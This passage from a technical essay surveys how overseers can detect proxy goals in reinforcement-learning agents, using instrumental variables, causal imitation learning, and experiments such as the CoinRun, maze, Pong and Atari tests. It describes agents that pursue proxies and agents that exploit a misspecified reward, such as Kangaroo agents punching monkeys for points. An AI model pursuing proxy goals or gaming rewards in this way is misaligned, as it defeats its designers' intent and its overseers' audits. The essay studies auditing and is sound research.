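Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the goal more directly, because it learns the reward itself. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, consider rewards learned from several experts who each do the task well but have their own habits. The usual practice is to pool all the demonstrations under the single label "expert". States that one expert happens to favour then become correlated with that label, and the learned reward encourages the agent to visit them. An agent trained on this reward may do badly once the environment's dynamics change, because it is following the habits of individual experts.

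To fix this, they treat each expert as a separate environment. They assume that the experts' preferences act like interventions that leave the task unchanged. The probability that a step counts as expert-level, given the right features of that step, should then be the same for every expert. They add a training term that favours reward functions with this property.

They also describe a subtler way false correlations can arise, when the demonstrations record states but not actions. The next state depends on both the action and the environment's dynamics, so a learner that sees the next state without the action can come to associate "expert-level" with features of a particular expert's setting.

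Ovinnikov and colleagues tested the approach in small environments, where they could inspect the recovered reward function directly, and in large continuous ones, where they trained new policies on that function. In the large environments, they changed the dynamics and scored the policies by the true reward. These policies scored higher than those trained on rewards learned without the added term.

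In the coin example, the outcome depends on how the experts differ. Suppose one expert likes to jump on enemies and another avoids them, and both collect coins wherever they are. Comparing the two would remove the enemies from the reward and keep the coin. But if both experts played only the standard training levels, a reward for reaching the end would fit both of them, and the added term would not penalise it.

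## Using natural variation when the variable cannot be set: instrumental variables

When coefficients shift between environments, an overseer learns that the logs are missing something, but not what the correct coefficient is. An instrumental variable can sometimes supply it. The method suits an overseer who has only logs, cannot set the variable of interest, and suspects that a hidden common cause influences both that variable and the agent's actions. The instrument is a source of variation that moves the variable and can affect the action only through it. (The name has nothing to do with an agent's means to an end.)

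A trained agent's actions depend only on what it observes, apart from any memory or built-in randomness, so a hidden common cause can affect them only through something the agent sees. Suppose the logs record the coin's position and the agent's moves, but not the exit at the end of the level. The level's layout is then a hidden common cause of the coin's position and the agent's moves, and it affects the moves through the exit.

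The agent's own policy can also create correlations by acting as a confounder, as *Bad Habits* (2023) describes. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives the example of an agent that needs a key to open a door. An agent following the best policy always has the key by the time it reaches a certain square, so its logs show a return of +1 from there. If someone put the agent directly on that square, it might not have the key, and the return could be +1 or −1.

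### Three conditions

Write X for the coin's side, Y for the agent's move and Z for the instrument. Z has to meet three conditions:

- **Relevance:** Z changes X.
- **Independence:** Z shares no cause with Y.
- **Exclusion:** Z affects Y only through X.

*An introduction to instrumental variable assumptions, validation and estimation* gives random assignment in a clinical trial as an ideal instrument. Some patients don't take the drug they are assigned, perhaps because they are too ill, so comparing those who took it with those who didn't would be misleading. But the assignment is random, and it normally affects recovery only by changing who takes the drug.

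Data can confirm relevance, but as *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) notes, researchers have to argue for the other two conditions from theory or knowledge of the subject. An overseer who can read the code that generates a game's levels can do this more easily, because the code shows what each random number affects. In many games a single seed, the number from which the program builds a level, determines the walls, the enemies and the background as well as the coin. Such a seed violates exclusion if the agent responds to anything else it determines besides the coin. A random number used only to place the coin is a better instrument.

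### A worked example

Take an invented game in which the coin and the exit can each be on the left or the right. Part of the seed randomly selects one of two rules for placing the coin. The first rule puts the coin on the left in 10% of levels, and the second in 60%. The agent goes left in 12% of levels under the first rule and 17% under the second. With Z = 0 for the first rule and Z = 1 for the second, the Wald ratio estimates the effect of the coin's side on the agent's move:

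(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0]) = (0.17 − 0.12) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10.

We divide because changing the rule moves the coin in only half the levels, so a change of 5 percentage points across all levels means a change of 10 points in the levels where the coin moved. The ratio would be 1 for an agent that always went towards the coin and 0 for one that ignored it.

Two-stage least squares gives the same answer through two regressions. The first predicts the coin's side from the rule, X̂ = 0.10 + 0.50Z. The second predicts the agent's move from X̂, Ŷ = 0.11 + 0.10X̂. This method can also include other recorded variables and several instruments.

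To see what the instrument corrects, suppose the agent's true probability of going left is

0.03 + 0.10X + 0.80E,

where X and E equal 1 if the coin and the exit, respectively, are on the left. The exit is on the left in 10% of levels under both rules. The first rule always puts the coin at the exit. The second does the same when the exit is on the left, but it also puts the coin on the left in some levels where the exit is on the right. These assumptions reproduce the 12% and 17% above. An overseer who didn't record the exit would get these estimates:

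| Comparison | Estimated effect of the coin |
|---|---|
| Left coins against right coins, first rule only | 0.90 |
| Left coins against right coins, both rules in equal numbers | 0.33 |
| Wald ratio | 0.10 |

In the first two comparisons, the coin's estimated effect includes much of the exit's effect, because levels with a coin on the left are more likely to have the exit there too. The Wald ratio avoids this because it compares the two rules, and the exit is on the left equally often under both.

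An overseer who only wants to know whether the coin matters at all can skip the division. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains that the association between instrument and outcome is a valid test for an effect, although it doesn't measure the effect's size. With 1,000 levels under each rule, the rise from 12% to 17% is about three standard errors, so the agent probably doesn't ignore the coin completely. The standard error of the Wald ratio is about 0.03.

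### When the seed also moves the exit

An agent that ignores the coin could produce the same figures. Suppose it goes left in 84% of levels with the exit on the left and in 4% of the others. If the seed also raised the share of left exits from 10% to 16.25%, this agent would go left in 12% of levels under the first rule and 17% under the second. The Wald ratio would again be 0.10, although the coin has no effect on the agent.

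In general, if the exit's effect on the agent is γ, the ratio is wrong by

γ × (change in the share of left exits) / (change in the share of left coins).

The error can have either sign. If the seed moved exits to the right while moving coins to the left, an agent that pursued both could appear to ignore the coin. More data would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

This is also why the method does not work on logs from CoinRun's original training levels. The coin is always on the right in those levels, so no seed changes its side and the ratio's denominator is zero. In a mirrored version where the coin and the exit switched sides together, the seed would move the coin, but it would also move the exit, which violates exclusion. The method requires logs in which the coin's side varies without the exit moving too.

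### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes the variable. Suppose the second rule put the coin on the left in only 12% of levels, against 10% under the first. With 1,000 levels per rule, the Wald ratio's standard error would rise from 0.03 to roughly 0.7, too large to be useful for a quantity that should lie between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.03 again would take about 500,000 levels per rule. A weak instrument also magnifies the error from violations of exclusion. If the seed raised the share of left exits by one percentage point and γ was 0.8, the error would be 0.016 with the original rules but 0.4 with the 10% and 12% rules.

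Statisticians measure an instrument's strength with the first-stage F-statistic, which compares the instrument's effect on X with the sampling noise. F is about 760 for the original rules and about 2 for the weak ones. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) gives the usual rule of thumb that when F is below 10, the estimate is biased and its confidence interval is unreliable. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) cites a stricter threshold of 16.38 for a single instrument, but warns that abandoning studies with a low F worsens the distortions in those that remain.

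*One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) presents the single-instrument case as less of a concern. The standard error grows as the instrument gets weaker, so the confidence interval usually still covers the true value unless the hidden influences on X and on Y are extremely closely correlated. An overseer should take this exception seriously, because a proxy goal is a problem precisely when it nearly always accompanies the intended one. In the weak version of the example, the correlation between these hidden influences is about 0.75.

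### Only the levels that the instrument moves

The estimate also applies only to levels where the coin's side depends on the rule. In the example, the coin is on the left under both rules in 10% of levels and on the right under both in 40%, so the Wald ratio describes the other 50%. Trial statisticians call the corresponding patients "compliers", who take the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it. If the second rule moved coins only in open levels, the estimate would not cover the agent's behavior in narrow tunnels.

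Even within those levels, 0.10 is an average. The agent might always follow the coin in a tenth of them and ignore it in the rest, or the coin might slightly raise its chance of going left in all of them. In the first case, the agent might have learned to pursue coins in one kind of level, which the overseer would very much want to know.

This reading of the ratio also requires the instrument never to push the variable the wrong way. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* states the condition as an absence of "defiers". Suppose the second rule moved the coin to the left in 55% of levels and to the right in 5%, which would still raise the share of left coins from 10% to 60%. If the coin's effect was 0.1 in the larger group and 1 in the smaller, the ratio would be

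(0.55 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 1) / 0.50 = 0.01.

The overseer would conclude that the coin hardly matters, even though it has an effect in every level that the rule changes. The overseer could find this problem by reading the level generator's code, if the code shows where each rule would put the coin in the same level.

### Hidden causes in imitation learning

Most of the closely related research concerns imitation learning. Its standard method, behavioural cloning, trains a policy to predict an expert's action from the recorded situation. This method can go wrong if the records leave out something that influenced the expert.

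*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes drones that film highway traffic from above. The footage shows where the cars are and how fast they move, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also uses. In a simplified numerical version, the driver always earns a reward of 1. A clone that perfectly reproduces how often the driver accelerates in each recorded situation earns 0.5 on average, because its choices are unrelated to the tail light. An instrument would not fix this, because the clone still cannot see the light when it drives.

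An imitator that remembers its past actions can also mistake them for evidence. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down for ice. A self-driving car trained on their data might conclude from its own high speed that there is no ice.

They also use a game with five levers, one of which pays out three-quarters of the time and the others a quarter of the time. The expert knows the good lever and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a clone pulls a lever at random and gets nothing. By Bayes' rule, the clone should now give that lever an 8% chance of being the good one, down from 20%. But if it treats its own pull as an expert's choice, it raises the chance to 33% and tends to keep pulling the same lever. Vuorio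 and colleagues' remedy, which doesn't use instruments, is to let the imitator explore, then train a model to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds, and use that model to train the policy.

### Past states as instruments

Instruments do help when the hidden cause is noise that the expert did not intend to follow. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) considers a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight in persistent wind. A gust disturbs one recorded action, which changes the quadcopter's position, and also disturbs the next action. This creates a correlation between position and action that doesn't reflect the pilot's skill. The paper distinguishes this case from that of an imitator that copies a dashboard light, where the learner sees everything that influenced the expert.

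A simple linear version, not one of their experiments, shows the size of the problem. Let s_t be the quadcopter's distance from its intended line, a_t the recorded action and u_t a random gust:

s_t = s_{t−1} + a_{t−1}
a_t = −½ s_t + u_t + u_{t−1}.

The pilot tries to correct half of the deviation at each step. The gust u_{t−1} appears in both a_t and s_t, because it was part of the previous action. In the long run, the variance of s_t is four times that of a gust, and the covariance of s_t with the noise in a_t equals the variance of one gust. Behavioural cloning therefore estimates a coefficient of −½ + ¼ = −¼, so the clone corrects deviations half as strongly as the pilot.

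The previous state, s_{t−1}, is a valid instrument because it helps determine s_t, came before the gusts that affect a_t, and influences a_t only through s_t. Dividing the covariance of a_t and s_{t−1} by the covariance of s_t and s_{t−1} gives −½, the coefficient in the pilot's actual rule.

Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms that extend this idea to neural networks. DoubIL first trains an ordinary clone. It then starts a simulator from each past state and lets the clone act, which produces a new version of the next state with fresh noise. A second policy is trained to predict the expert's recorded action from this simulated state, which was not affected by the same gust as the action. ResiduIL, which needs no simulator, trains the policy against an adversary trained to predict the policy's errors from the past state, until the past state no longer helps to predict them.

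They tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and on two simulated walking robots, with noise that affected two successive actions. Across four runs per task, both algorithms matched the expert's intended actions better than behavioural cloning. With enough data, both nearly matched the expert's performance on the robots. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if both policies are learned accurately, the clone's action in a given state differs from the instrument-based policy's action by the average hidden noise in that state. A large difference is therefore a sign of confounding, like the gap between 0.33 and 0.10 in the coin example.

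When noise lasts longer, the algorithm has to use an older state as the instrument, which makes the instrument weaker. In the quadcopter equations, the current state has a correlation of 0.75 with the state one step back, 0.38 with the state two steps back and 0.19 with the state three steps back. Swamy and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much performance the policy loses, and this bound rises as the instrument weakens.

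### Expert knowledge and longer-lasting noise

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider both hidden facts that the expert knows and noise that the expert doesn't see. In their example, an airline's pricing expert knows about seasonal demand, which is missing from the data. Fluctuating operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but the expert doesn't know them when choosing a profit margin. The imitator should infer demand from past prices and sales without copying the effect of the costs.

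Their method, DML-IL, uses the history up to k steps ago as the instrument, where k is large enough that the current noise is independent of that history. One model learns to generate the missing k steps from that history, and a second learns to predict the expert's action from the generated histories. The method assumes that noise adds to the expert's intended action and that the user knows k or an upper limit on it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally cannot be verified from data.

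Each method trained on 40 recordings of 500 steps, with k varied from 1 to 20. In the airline task, behavioural cloning did about as badly as a random policy, even with access to the history. ResiduIL did better by removing the noise, and DML-IL did best because it also inferred demand. By k = 20, DML-IL had lost most of its advantage over ResiduIL, since events 20 steps ago revealed little about current demand. DML-IL also did best on three simulated robots whose target speed was available only to the expert.

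Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, address the problem of choosing the past state. They found that Swamy and colleagues' algorithms did much worse when noise affected three successive actions instead of two, because the previous state was no longer a valid instrument. Their method, C2L, tests past states one at a time, starting with the most recent:

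1. It uses the candidate state as an instrument to estimate the expert's policy.
2. It subtracts the estimated actions from the recorded ones.
3. It checks whether the remaining errors are statistically independent of the candidate, and accepts the candidate if they are.

The first step makes the errors average zero for every value of the candidate, so the third step tests for subtler ways the errors might depend on the candidate, such as varying more widely for some values than others. In a linear system with normally distributed noise, no such dependence remains, and Zeng and colleagues prove that every candidate passes, even an invalid one. They also prove that under other conditions, given unlimited data, only valid candidates pass.

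C2L's accuracy in picking valid instruments eventually exceeded 80% in every setting tested and reached about 90% on the simulated robots. The tests used 10 to 50 expert recordings, noise lasting three to seven steps, and several noise distributions. Because data alone cannot establish independence and exclusion, C2L also assumes a causal graph in which past states affect the expert's action only through the current state. An expert or a trained agent with a memory could violate this assumption.

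### From an expert's policy to an agent's goal

These imitation studies estimate what an expert would do, on average, if placed in a given state. They do not audit a trained agent or identify its goal, and even a perfectly recovered policy can fit more than one goal. Inferring a reward from the logs does not avoid the confounding either. In a driving example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the front car's unrecorded deceleration affects both the driver's action and the distance between the cars, and standard inverse reinforcement learning fails to match the driver's performance.

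Other uses of instruments in machine learning also have different aims. The survey *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) lists two uses in reinforcement learning, improving policies and estimating from logs how well a policy would perform. Liao, Fu and colleagues (2021) use instruments in *Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* to learn how an environment responds to actions. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) comes closer to auditing because it examines a trained image network. Its instrument is the change in the network's internal features when someone alters a picture to fool it, and it aims to find which features affect the network's robustness. No published study appears to use an instrument to determine which goal a trained agent pursues,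 so the coin example is an inference from the method.

Such an audit would ideally estimate the effects of the coin and the exit together, which takes at least two instruments. Suppose the logs also record the exit, and a second random number sometimes moves the coin and the exit to the left together. It raises both shares from 10% to 50%, and leftward moves rise from 12% to 48%. With β for the coin's effect and γ for the exit's, the two instruments give two equations:

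0.05 = 0.50β
0.36 = 0.40β + 0.40γ.

The solution is β = 0.10 and γ = 0.80, so the agent mainly follows the exit. These values remain correct if an unrecorded wall also influences the agent, as long as neither random number affects the wall. The calculation assumes each effect is the same in all levels.

An overseer who can run the agent on chosen inputs has little need for instruments, because setting the coin's position directly requires fewer assumptions. Instruments are more useful to someone who receives only logs, such as a customer of the company that runs the agent. The same reasoning could apply to a language model if training it on certain documents changed one belief and affected its behaviour only through that belief.

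Logs can also lack the necessary cases altogether. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) considers an auditor who wants to evaluate one policy using logs generated by another. It defines "audit blind spots" as situations that the evaluated policy often visits but the logs barely cover. If the logging policy never reaches some of these situations, collecting more of its logs won't cover them, so the paper proposes adding runs designed to reach them.

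## Moving the intended goal and the proxy apart in the environment

Someone who can edit a game can build levels that separate the coin from the end of the level, instead of searching logs for levels where this happened by chance. They can design the levels so that each rival explanation of the agent's behaviour predicts something different. Most of the direct evidence about proxy goals comes from experiments of this kind.

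### The two-by-two design

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the character starts in the middle of a corridor. The coin and the end of the level can each be to its left or right, which gives four kinds of level. The table shows how often the agent would go right in each kind, under four hypotheses about what it follows. The "mixed" agent heads for the end in 80% of levels and for the coin in the other 20%.

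| Coin | End | Follows the coin | Follows the end | Always goes right | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Right | Left | 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Left | Right | 0% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Left | Left | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

CoinRun's training levels all belong in the top row, where all the suppositions lead to the same prediction. Only the two middle rows can separate "coin" from "end". Separating "coin" from "always right" requires a level with the coin on the left, and separating "end" from "always right" requires a level with the end on the left. The agent can only go left or right, so no single row separates all three suppositions, but the two middle rows together do.

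The mixed agent can be recognised by how often it turns right. Moving the coin from left to right raises its share of right turns by 20 percentage points, whichever side the end is on, and moving the end from left to right raises it by 80. These averages don't show whether the agent chooses randomly between the coin and the end in every level, or always takes a nearby coin and otherwise heads for the end. An overseer could find out by sorting the levels by the agent's distance from the coin.

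Testing all four rows also reveals cases where the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose an agent recognises coins only when they are next to the end wall, and runs right when it sees none. It would go left only in the bottom row. An overseer who tested only the third row would see it run away from the coin and conclude that coins don't affect its behaviour.

Even with all four rows, we can't tell whether an agent that always runs right is pursuing "right" or never learned to run left. The second explanation is a real possibility in CoinRun, where the character always starts at the left.

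### The CoinRun follow-ups

In Langosco and colleagues' displaced-coin levels, the end stays on the right and the coin is somewhere else, which corresponds roughly to the third row. An agent that just runs right will still bump into some of these coins, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would touch it. Even the agents that had always trained with the coin at the end touched it more often than that. The coin probably influenced them weakly, which makes them slightly mixed.

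The researchers also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000 levels, already made a large difference, and higher shares helped more. The researchers separately counted how often each agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for a wrong goal.

Moving the coin cannot show whether the agent is heading for the end or always going right, because the end is still on the right. Once the character has run through the permeable wall, however, the wall is on its left, so the two goals lead to different behavior. The character never stopped or turned back in 114 cases, so the true rate of doing either is very unlikely to exceed about 2.6%.

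Langosco and colleagues tested the critic, which estimates future reward, without having the agent play. They showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and found that its estimates didn't depend on the coin. They also made attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but the maps alone couldn't rule out that the coin had some effect, which the comparison of images with and without the coin tested more directly.

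### Position, colour and shape

In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, a mouse searched for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

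This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was. A likely explanation is that an agent can head for the upper right and look for cheese once it gets there. Such a policy would lose little reward in training, and it would use the agent's position in the maze partly as a cue. Other researchers have since redirected a similar maze agent by editing activations inside its network.

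In the maze with the yellow line, both test objects, the yellow gem and the red line, appear at random places, so position doesn't confound the comparison. The agent preferred the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so this agent clearly favoured the gem.

Whether that was a mistake depends on which feature the designers wanted the agent to follow. The training reward didn't settle this, because every rewarded object was both yellow and a line, and an experiment can only show which feature the agent does follow. The result also comes from one pair of colours, and many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents chose the line when it was green.

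### When a means becomes useless

To tell a means from a goal, an experimenter can make the means useless and see whether the agent still pursues it. In the game of keys and chests, this only requires changing the number of each. Suppose a maze has four chests and eight keys, and each key opens one chest. The first four keys the agent picks up are useful, but the fifth is not, however many chests the agent has opened by then, because it has already collected a key for every chest. An agent that pursues keys only to open chests has no reason to go out of its way for the fifth.

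The agent never faced this choice in training, where chests outnumbered keys. It may have collected every key in the test mazes only because it had little reason to avoid detours. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour reduces the value of the next chest by only 2%.

Another observation is harder to explain that way. The screen displays the agent's collected keys in the top right corner. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach those pictures instead of opening chests it could have opened, giving up reward for keys it already had. This suggests that the agent was drawn to the sight of a key, whether or not the key was useful.

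### Ruling out incompetence

A low score in a changed level could mean that the agent is pursuing a different goal or that it can no longer act competently. Shah and colleagues' anti-expert experiment separates these explanations particularly well because the agent scored worse than one that stands still. An incompetent agent would rarely score that low, since collecting one penalty after another takes skill at navigating the landscape. The agent also kept following its partner even though it could see the penalties, so it wasn't following only as long as doing so earned reward.

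Most games have no penalty for pursuing the proxy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the proxy separately. They trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes with 13 by 13 squares, and rewarded it only for the cheese. Afterwards they calculated what the same mouse would have earned if the reward had been for reaching the top left corner, where the cheese had usually been in training. The three scores together give a diagnosis:

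| Agent | Intended score, ordinary levels | Intended score, distinguishing levels | Proxy score, distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the intended goal | High | High | Usually low |
| Pursues the proxy goal | High | Low | High |
| Loses its competence | High | Low | Low |

They used the same method in two other games. In one, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy was reaching the dish. To encourage agents to rely on the dish, the input showed it in six identical layers and the cheese in only one. In the other, a version of keys and chests, they counted how many keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels had only three chests, so carrying more than three keys was a sign that the mouse had collected too many.

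The agents that did poorly on the intended goal in distinguishing levels generally matched the middle row. They did well in ordinary levels, but in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried too many keys.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

An overseer can also train the agent on distinguishing levels, but needs to know how many to include. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of these levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten and compared two kinds of training. Domain randomization, the standard method, draws every batch of levels from the same fixed mixture. Regret-based training adds an adversary, a procedure that selects the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the agent's reward.

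The adversary keeps a store of 4,096 levels. If the agent always heads for the corner, its regret is near zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The rare levels that distinguish the two goals therefore accumulate in the store, and the agent trains on them more often. One version of the method only reuses levels that the generator has produced. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also edits copies of them, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

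| Game | Domain randomization | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needs about 10% distinguishing levels | Every version succeeds with 1%, and some with less |
| Cheese on a dish | Needs about 1% | Can succeed with less |
| Keys and chests | Needs about 10% | Can succeed with less, but one version does worse than domain randomization |

The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is not a general rule, because two of these three games needed about 10% with domain randomization.

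The exception in the last row was ACCEL with estimated regret. This estimate is the agent's best result so far in a level minus its current average in that level. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is close to zero, however much reward it is missing. Agents rarely had a good run by luck in mazes with few chests, so the adversary missed these levels, which mattered most. When the researchers calculated regret exactly, ACCEL prevented most misgeneralization in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

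When there were no distinguishing levels, neither version in the main comparison could help, because neither could create one. A variant of ACCEL that was free to move the cheese succeeded even then. With regret-based training, designers don't have to pick out the distinguishing levels themselves, but the program must still be able to make the right kind of change. The reward must also be correct in those rare levels. That is easy to arrange for cheese, but designers of more complicated tasks may not have thought about what they want in such unusual situations.

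Training needs to compare the agent's reward with the best possible reward in each level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training for the highest reward in the worst level can still produce goal misgeneralization. In some of their mazes, for example, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, so every policy scores zero. The worst case is then the same for every policy, and training doesn't push the agent to improve elsewhere. Regret in these mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret chooses levels where the agent could do better.

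### Pong and the opponent's paddle

CoinRun's designers knew in advance which proxy to separate from the intended goal, but in the Atari game Pong, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a misleading cue that they hadn't planted. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes agents whose decisions people can read. One component lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations such as distances, and a decision tree chooses the move. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

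This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball was 0.996. The paddle may even be a more reliable signal than the ball, since the ball flickers on the screen.

To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. Scores fell to the level of random play for both their readable agents and ordinary deep networks. The researchers then trained new readable agents without information about the opponent. These agents could play both versions, so information about the ball is enough to play well. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes the same flaw in a small network that received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers.

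Delfosse and colleagues call this a misaligned goal, but causal confusion seems a better description. The agent probably uses the opponent's paddle as a cue to where the ball will be, and an agent that plays no better than chance isn't competently pursuing any goal. Hiding the opponent also shows the agents an image they had never seen.

In a later test that keeps everything visible, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, changed Pong's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The opponent's paddle then no longer follows the ball when the agent has to position its own paddle. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, from −21 to 21, and random play gets about −20.7.

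| Training method | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly against an easier opponent. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so reliance on the opponent isn't inevitable. An agent that lines its paddle up with the opponent's would miss many balls in the new version, which fits the low scores. A more direct test would record, frame by frame, whether the agent's paddle follows the ball or the opponent's paddle.

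### Easier games and lost competence

The Pong test belongs to a larger set of changed Atari games that Blüml and colleagues built. They mostly made the games easier, because an agent's failure in a harder game might just reflect the difficulty. To test whether the changed games were easier, they had more than 120 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and a changed version. People did better in 13 of the changed games and worse in two. The agents' scores fell in most of the changed games, and even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15.

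These results are strong evidence that the agents depend on incidental features of their games. They are weaker evidence about the agents' goals, because the study has no measure like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proxy score. An agent can lose its competence in a game even if the game is easier for people, and the agents seem to have failed in three of the games for different reasons.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. Recolouring all the bricks red made little difference to the PPO agent, which scored 413 instead of 391. Recolouring the paddle and ball red reduced its score to 4. The agent probably could no longer make out the ball or the paddle. That would be a failure of perception, so the low score would not be evidence about its goal.

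In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road. When all the cars were stopped, the DQN agent's score fell from 27 to 0, while IMPALA's rose from 33 to 35. Perhaps the DQN agent had learned to wait for cars to pass, and the stopped cars never did. If so, it had learned a bad habit but might still have been trying to cross.

In Kangaroo, the reward is misspecified. In the game's story, a mother kangaroo rescues her joey, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points than completing the level. Agents therefore learn to stay at the bottom and punch. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and their coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. The change removed the danger, but it also removed the targets the agent had been rewarded for attacking.

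### Testing explanations drawn from heat maps

Before running such experiments, researchers often look at saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of the screen that matter to a network, similar to the attribution maps of the CoinRun critic. These maps were misleading for Pong. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes an agent whose map highlighted little except its own paddle as the ball approached. In Delfosse and colleagues' maps, both paddles and the ball stood out, so the agent seemed to consider everything a good player would. Neither set of maps revealed that an agent was using the opponent's paddle in place of the ball.

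*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. Of the 46 claims about agents' behaviour it found in 11 papers, only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One problem is that the maps are typically made by blurring or masking part of the picture and measuring how much the network's output changes, but the game itself could never produce the altered picture.

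Atrey and colleagues test claims based on saliency maps by turning them into predictions and then changing the game's state. A well-known claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap in the bricks that lets the ball reach the top rows. One saliency map highlighted the tunnel strongly. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should move with the tunnel. They mirrored the bricks, and in another version the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern didn't carry over to the new tunnel. The map was therefore poor evidence for the claim, but the experiment only compared maps, so it doesn't show where the agent aimed the ball.

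Every experiment of this kind risks being a "fat-hand" intervention, one that unintentionally changes something else that matters. For example, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo removes a source of points as well as a danger. Moving the coin in CoinRun has a milder side effect, since it leaves a bare wall at the end of the level, which the agent never saw in training. A useful check is to make an equally unfamiliar change that still lets the agent satisfy both goals with the same behavior. If the agent copes with that change but fails when the goals are separated, unfamiliarity alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

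### Rivals and levels that nobody tried

Each extra two-way feature doubles the number of rows in the design, so ten features would give 1,024. An overseer who only wants to separate a few named rivals needs far fewer, as the two middle rows of the first table show, but someone has to identify those rivals first. Without the permeable wall, "runs to the end" would have looked like a complete description of the CoinRun agent.

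Testing an agent with several goals requires more than one choice per level. If the agent values both the coin and the end of the level, a single choice shows only which it preferred at those distances. Letting the episode continue after the agent reaches one would show whether it then goes for the other. An overseer who stops the test once the agent collects a displaced coin might miss a second goal that matters in other levels.

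Even a single rival goal can go undetected in situations that the test doesn't cover. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 versions of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some trained agents found the cheese in most positions but failed in others. If an agent fails in 10% of positions, an overseer who tries five at random has a 59% chance of seeing no failures.

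## Imitators and reward models that rely on the wrong cue

The Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle had learned a misleading cue from a game with a correct reward. An agent that learns by imitation can pick up a misleading cue from the demonstrations. This is usually called causal confusion, a name that comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper illustrates it with two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One network sees the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well on the road. The network that sees the light has learned to brake when it is on, but the light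 only comes on after braking, so it can't prompt the network to start braking.

### Why accurate imitation can mislead

Suppose the driver brakes for 20 frames in a row out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. It therefore predicts 99% of the driver's actions correctly, but a car that follows it will never begin to brake.

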